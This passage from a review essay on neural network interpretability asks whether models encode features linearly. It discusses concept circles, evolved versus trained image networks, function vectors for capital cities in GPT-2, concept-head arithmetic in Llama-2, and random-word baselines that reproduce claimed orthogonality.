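The commenter suspects that linear codes can be proved to be the most robust but has no proof. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that the claim should treat writing features and reading them separately. These networks write features additively but read them through a ReLU, which removes interference better than any linear reading could. The essay's author adds that a network that memorizes its training data can bend its boundaries around individual examples, so the argument applies mainly to networks that generalize.

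**Researchers' tools find only linear structure.** According to the essay, its hypothesis fails if people easily recognize linear features but miss strongly nonlinear ones. A commenter points out that machine learning researchers know linear algebra better than other mathematics, so they may be treating every problem as linear. Another cites work on erasing concepts from activations, in which removing the information one nonlinear method could detect still left information that other nonlinear methods could use. The nonlinear probes described in the previous section are evidence against this explanation because they rarely beat linear ones by much, but those comparisons used features that people had already named.

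| Explanation | Where additive structure should appear | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts | near linear readouts, for features the output needs | equally strong structure in untrained networks |
| Additive data | already in counts or pixels | exact arithmetic for features that interact in the data |
| Tolerance of interference | most in layers that hold many features at once | no change when a crowded layer gets wider |
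| Linear tools | also for random groupings of words | edits that work on new inputs when control edits do not |

All four explanations could hold in a single network. In the experiments on DINOv3 and Gemma 4, replacing an activation function with a linear one made difference vectors more parallel or left them unchanged. This fits a network whose nonlinear parts disturb an additive code, but it doesn't show where the code came from.

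### The arrangement of the directions

Even a complete list of feature directions might leave out something important. In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel (2024) imagines that sparse autoencoders have succeeded perfectly, so researchers can describe every feature in a layer, say when it is active, and write each activation vector as a weighted sum of feature vectors. If superposition fully explained the structure of the layer's activations, researchers could use this description to build an equally good layer with the feature vectors in any set of nearly orthogonal directions, perhaps taking account of correlations between features.

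Mendel argues that the copy would be worse, because the positions of the feature vectors also carry information. The main evidence is the finding in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) that language models place the days of the week and the months on circles. Mendel stresses that the order of the days around the circle is the important finding, since related words would be close together anyway. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the result in terms of sparse autoencoders, where several directions jointly reconstruct what appears to be one multidimensional feature.

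The order of the days matters for latent arithmetic. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday have the same length, but their directions differ by 51 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.62). Adding Monday's step to Tuesday gives a point that misses Wednesday by 87 per cent of the step's length, although Wednesday is still the nearest day. Adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday, because the days run in roughly the opposite direction on that side of the circle. A list of seven day features isn't enough to predict any of these results, because it doesn't specify where the vectors lie. Rotating by 51 degrees around the circle moves any day to the next.

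Mendel suspects that such structure is common and that researchers found the circles first because a circle fits into a two-dimensional plot. Two-dimensional maps of autoencoder features also show detailed neighbourhoods, whereas random placement should give a structureless cloud. A thought experiment shows how feature directions could be a by-product of the tools used to find them. In a space where distance measures difference in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A method that looks for clusters would report "blue" and "boat" and perform well, even though the space was organized by distance rather than by a list of features.

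However, a model can contain an arrangement that it does not use. A toy network arranged the months in a circle merely because neighbouring months occur together in text, and Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers instead of moving around its month circle. Mendel makes the related point that a powerful method can find structure in the data that the model cannot use. The circles show that a list of directions does not fully describe a layer, but each arrangement must be tested separately to see whether later layers depend on it.

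### Two networks that draw the same skull

If the data or the required output determined a network's internal code, networks with the same outputs on every input should have similar codes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture made by running the network on every pixel shows its complete behaviour. Each hidden neuron's output over all pixels is also a picture, so one can see what every neuron computes.

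The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary program then altered the networks that generated them, including their wiring. Nobody set out to make a skull. The skull's ancestors were symmetric pictures at first, and later something like a face.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered perceptron that computes the same function. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull's colours by gradient descent. The two networks produce images that look identical.

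The hidden neurons differ between the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons carry the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches with fine detail unrelated to the skull, and the two sides don't become symmetric until the output, after 12 layers. Changing one weight of the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while changing one weight of the trained network distorts the picture.

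Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of code a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the shape of an eye, separately on the left and right. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

If a layer responds only to a pixel's distance from the vertical midline, two mirrored pixels have the same activation vector. The difference vector from cheek to eye socket is then the same on both sides of the face, so the parallelism is 1. In a layer without this symmetry, the two difference vectors can differ even if the finished picture is symmetric. The real skull isn't perfectly symmetric, so the evolved network could have this symmetry only approximately.

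A code that looks fractured might be tidy in another basis, since rotated features look mixed on every neuron. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because of the arbitrary fine detail in the neuron pictures. They also looked at principal components and moved the weights in random directions, which again distorted the trained network's skull and changed the evolved network's skull in meaningful ways. These checks make a simple rotation less plausible, but principal components are only one alternative basis, and often the wrong one for finding features. Training a linear probe to read distance from the midline or measuring parallelism between the two sides would be a more direct test.

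The weight changes also differ from latent arithmetic, which edits activations, and Kumar and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their work with image generators. Readers have to judge most of the evidence by eye. The team chose representative examples that show both networks at their best, and published the full set. It found the same contrast in two other pictures and in networks that use only ReLU. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) discusses one of these pictures, a butterfly whose trained copy produces a nearly identical image but has asymmetric neuron patterns.

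The experiment is good evidence that identical outputs, even over all possible inputs, do not determine the internal code. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each network learns a single picture and so its training does not reward a reusable concept of a face. The arguments from generalization and from interference predict additive codes only when many examples share features. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified code and leave testing this to future work. They also do not attribute the difference in internal codes to gradient descent alone. In earlier work, evolution toward a fixed target picture also produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder's visitors had found.

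Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from behaviour. GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials, but got the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 gets both right. They take the failure as a sign of a fractured code, but not the later success as proof of a unified one, since the network trained to draw a skull also produced a perfect image despite its fractured code. This position is consistent, but it means behaviour can only count in favour of their hypothesis, so settling the question requires looking at activations.

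### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something like a difference vector in a language model's own computation. In a transformer, attention and feed-forward layers both add to the running vector. Merullo and colleagues applied the model's final word-scoring matrix after each layer to see which word the running vector would predict at that point.

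In one experiment, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, was given one worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top-ranked word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The output of the feed-forward layer at that point, called o, caused the switch. Every transformer adds such outputs to its running vector, so the addition itself is not a new finding. The experiment still had to test whether the same o would turn "China" into "Beijing".

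For this test they used prompts that repeat three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China", which lead the model to predict the country again. The prompts contain no request for a capital city. They then replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with the fixed vector taken from one ordinary prompt. They made similar vectors for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb into the past tense.

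| Task | Typical rank of the right word, no edit | Right word ranked first after the edit | Edit had no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 10th | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letter | 5th | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7th (regular verbs) | 7.8% | 19% |

On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd, and past-tense forms of regular verbs rose from 7th to 3rd. The correct capitals of US states, which were not part of the original task, rose from 17th to 4th. A vector from a single prompt therefore carries the relation in a form that works for other words, but in two of the three tasks it completes the analogy in less than half of cases.

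A short calculation shows why both can be true. Let x be the running vector, and let w_capital and w_country be the output vectors of the two words. Leaving aside a final rescaling, adding o puts the capital above the country if

(w_capital - w_country) · o > (w_country - w_capital) · x.

The same o can raise every capital's score without equalling any country's own difference vector, as long as its dot product with each of those vectors is large enough. As with static word vectors, the result supports a shared component rather than exact parallelograms.

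The main control is the unedited model, which doesn't show whether another vector of the same size would work as well. A test that reversed the sign of the capital-letter vector is more informative. When Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers in the top third of the model, accuracy on answers that need a capital letter fell from 41 to 4.5 per cent. Putting the vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5 per cent, but putting in its negative reduced it to zero, so the vector's direction matters and not just its size.

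The mechanism seems to serve recall from memory. If the prompt already contains the answer, attention can copy it instead. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on a colour task whose answer could be copied, and by 73 points, to 1 per cent, on a version that required the model to capitalise the answer.

The pattern in which the argument leads first and the answer then replaces it also disappeared for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as a person's nationality. Exact arithmetic could not work for these relations anyway, for the same reason it could not work for American cities and their states. In the larger GPT-J, the capital-letter edit worked well, but the other two edits had weaker effects.

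These results fit the linear-readout explanation. The edits act in the last quarter of the model, close to the matrix that scores words, and they succeed whenever the dot products are right. The results are also hard to attribute to the tools alone, because the model itself produced the vector and the edit changed the model's output. Additive structure in the data may still be a source of the results, because the relations that work are largely those that also work in static word vectors.

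### Removing what the analogy does not need

A layer might contain additive features but fail an analogy test because its vectors also hold a lot of other information. In their earlier paper on Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues tested this idea using the model's attention heads, which move information between word positions. A head multiplies a word's vector by one matrix, V, and converts the result back with another, O, so the product OV determines what the head can copy. The same group had previously found "concept" heads, which copy meanings, and "token" heads, which copy spellings.

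Feucht and colleagues added the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads to form one matrix L. They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took its hidden vector from one layer. For Athens, Greece, China and Beijing, they then computed

L(Athens) - L(Greece) + L(China)

and checked whether L(Beijing) was the nearest vector among all words in the task. Accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the raw hidden vectors. For changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding", a matrix made from token heads also reached about 80 per cent, compared with about 30 for raw vectors.

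The interaction vector d makes clear what L does. The raw analogy misses by 4d, and after the transformation it misses by 4Ld. The improvement means that much of d lies in directions that L shrinks. A matrix that discarded everything would also reduce the miss to zero, but it would make all words identical, so the test has to check that the right word is still closest. It does, and the controls address other possibilities:

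- The sum of the OV matrices of all attention heads did worse than the selected heads on most tasks. The exceptions were three grammatical ones: adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.
- Keeping only the strongest 256 of L's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the useful part of the space is small.
- On capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when prompted with five examples.

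The test also allows the words in the question as answers. Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers were often one of these words, a failure that the usual rule of excluding them hides. But the program chooses among the words in one task rather than a whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier.

Some relations fail because of the arithmetic itself, whatever the model. "Opposite" would require possible - impossible to equal impossible - possible, which is true only if the two vectors are the same. Other failures remain puzzling. For example, the arithmetic did less well on present participles, which should be simple, than on capitals.

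The heads came from a study of copying, not from a search for directions that solve analogies, so the good scores are less likely to come from fitting the test. The result also supports the explanation based on linear readouts, since the structure appears in what particular linear maps extract. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) similarly concludes that linear representations of concepts appear in some subspaces that matter for the task. Feucht and colleagues speculate on their paper's website that the capital vectors of Merullo and colleagues are the same as the differences between capitals and countries in their concept subspace. The two results agree even if this is wrong, but comparing the vectors in one model would settle the question.

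### Word length as a distractor

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a riskier method. They looked for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b by computing the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouping similar differences. They also looked for trapezoids, in which two difference vectors are parallel but unequal in length, so parallelism is 1 but the arithmetic still fails. They first searched sparse autoencoder directions and found mostly noise.

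To find out why, they examined the model's own vectors for pairs of words with known relations. In the earliest layer, the differences between paired vectors varied most along a direction that tracked word length, specifically the length of each word's last token (the unit of text the model processes). For example, Austria and Vienna are similar in length, but Switzerland is much longer than Bern.

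An invented example shows how much harm this can do. One coordinate is the number of letters in a word, and another rises by 3 from a country to its capital. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (-1, 3), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (-7, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.66, and using the first step in place of the second gives an error 79 per cent as long as the correct step. Without the letter-count coordinate, both steps are 3 and the analogy is exact.

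Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which labelled groups differ a lot from one another but vary little internally. Each group consisted of the difference vectors for one relation. Their plots show that the groups became much tighter and the parallelograms much better, but the researchers don't report the gain as accuracy on analogies.

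This evidence is weaker than Feucht's because the method uses labels to select directions in which differences with the same label agree. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, some such directions could exist by chance. Computing the projection from half of the word pairs and testing it on the rest would show how much of the improvement is real, and shuffling the labels would give a baseline. The word-length result convincingly explains why raw analogies fail, but it is less certain whether the cleaned-up parallelograms reflect structure in the model or are produced by the method.

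### Orthogonality that random words reproduce

In one case, researchers ran the random baseline, and it reproduced the claimed result. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It reported that categories form polytopes, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, with one corner for each category. It also reported that hierarchy corresponds to right angles. For example, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3 appeared to confirm this.

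Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the published code on words that should not show this geometry. One set contained emotions, where joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions. The other contained five meaningless categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both sets showed the same orthogonality as the animals, and the meaningless categories formed the same kind of polytope. Animal categories also formed this kind of polytope when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

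They trace the orthogonality to two causes. The original method first "whitens" the word vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction and without correlation. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, this can make all the word vectors orthogonal. Suppose that three of them, e1, e2 and e3, have length 1, and that someone declares them to be a category with average g = (e1 + e2 + e3)/3. Then

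(e1 - g) · g = 1/3 - 1/3 = 0.

The step from the category to its member is exactly orthogonal to the category, whichever three words one chose.

Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair orthogonal. But random vectors in a space with n dimensions have cosine similarities of around 1/√n, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. One should therefore expect unrelated concepts to be nearly orthogonal. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* sets out to explain the nearly orthogonal directions of unrelated concepts, and the same baseline applies to them.

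The polytopes are even easier to obtain. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and another random point in a high-dimensional space has almost no chance of falling inside it.

This is the clearest support for the explanation that the results come from researchers' tools, but it applies to the test rather than to the concept of "animal". Golechha and colleagues show that a random grouping passes the test, which makes passing uninformative, but they don't show that trained word vectors have no hierarchy. Their results are plots, and comparing shapes could miss differences in size. A commenter on an earlier version of their work, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with random words from Gemma's vocabulary. The random words formed such shapes too, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the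 animals.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains hierarchy by how often words appear near one another. It predicts that the main principal components will separate broad branches of a taxonomy first and finer branches later. The researchers found this order in word2vec vectors for branches of WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and then in language models. This account does not require exact right angles between concepts, and the order of the splits is a more specific prediction than near-orthogonality, which random words satisfy by default. If this account holds up, the hierarchy is real but comes from the text, as the explanation based on additive data would suggest.
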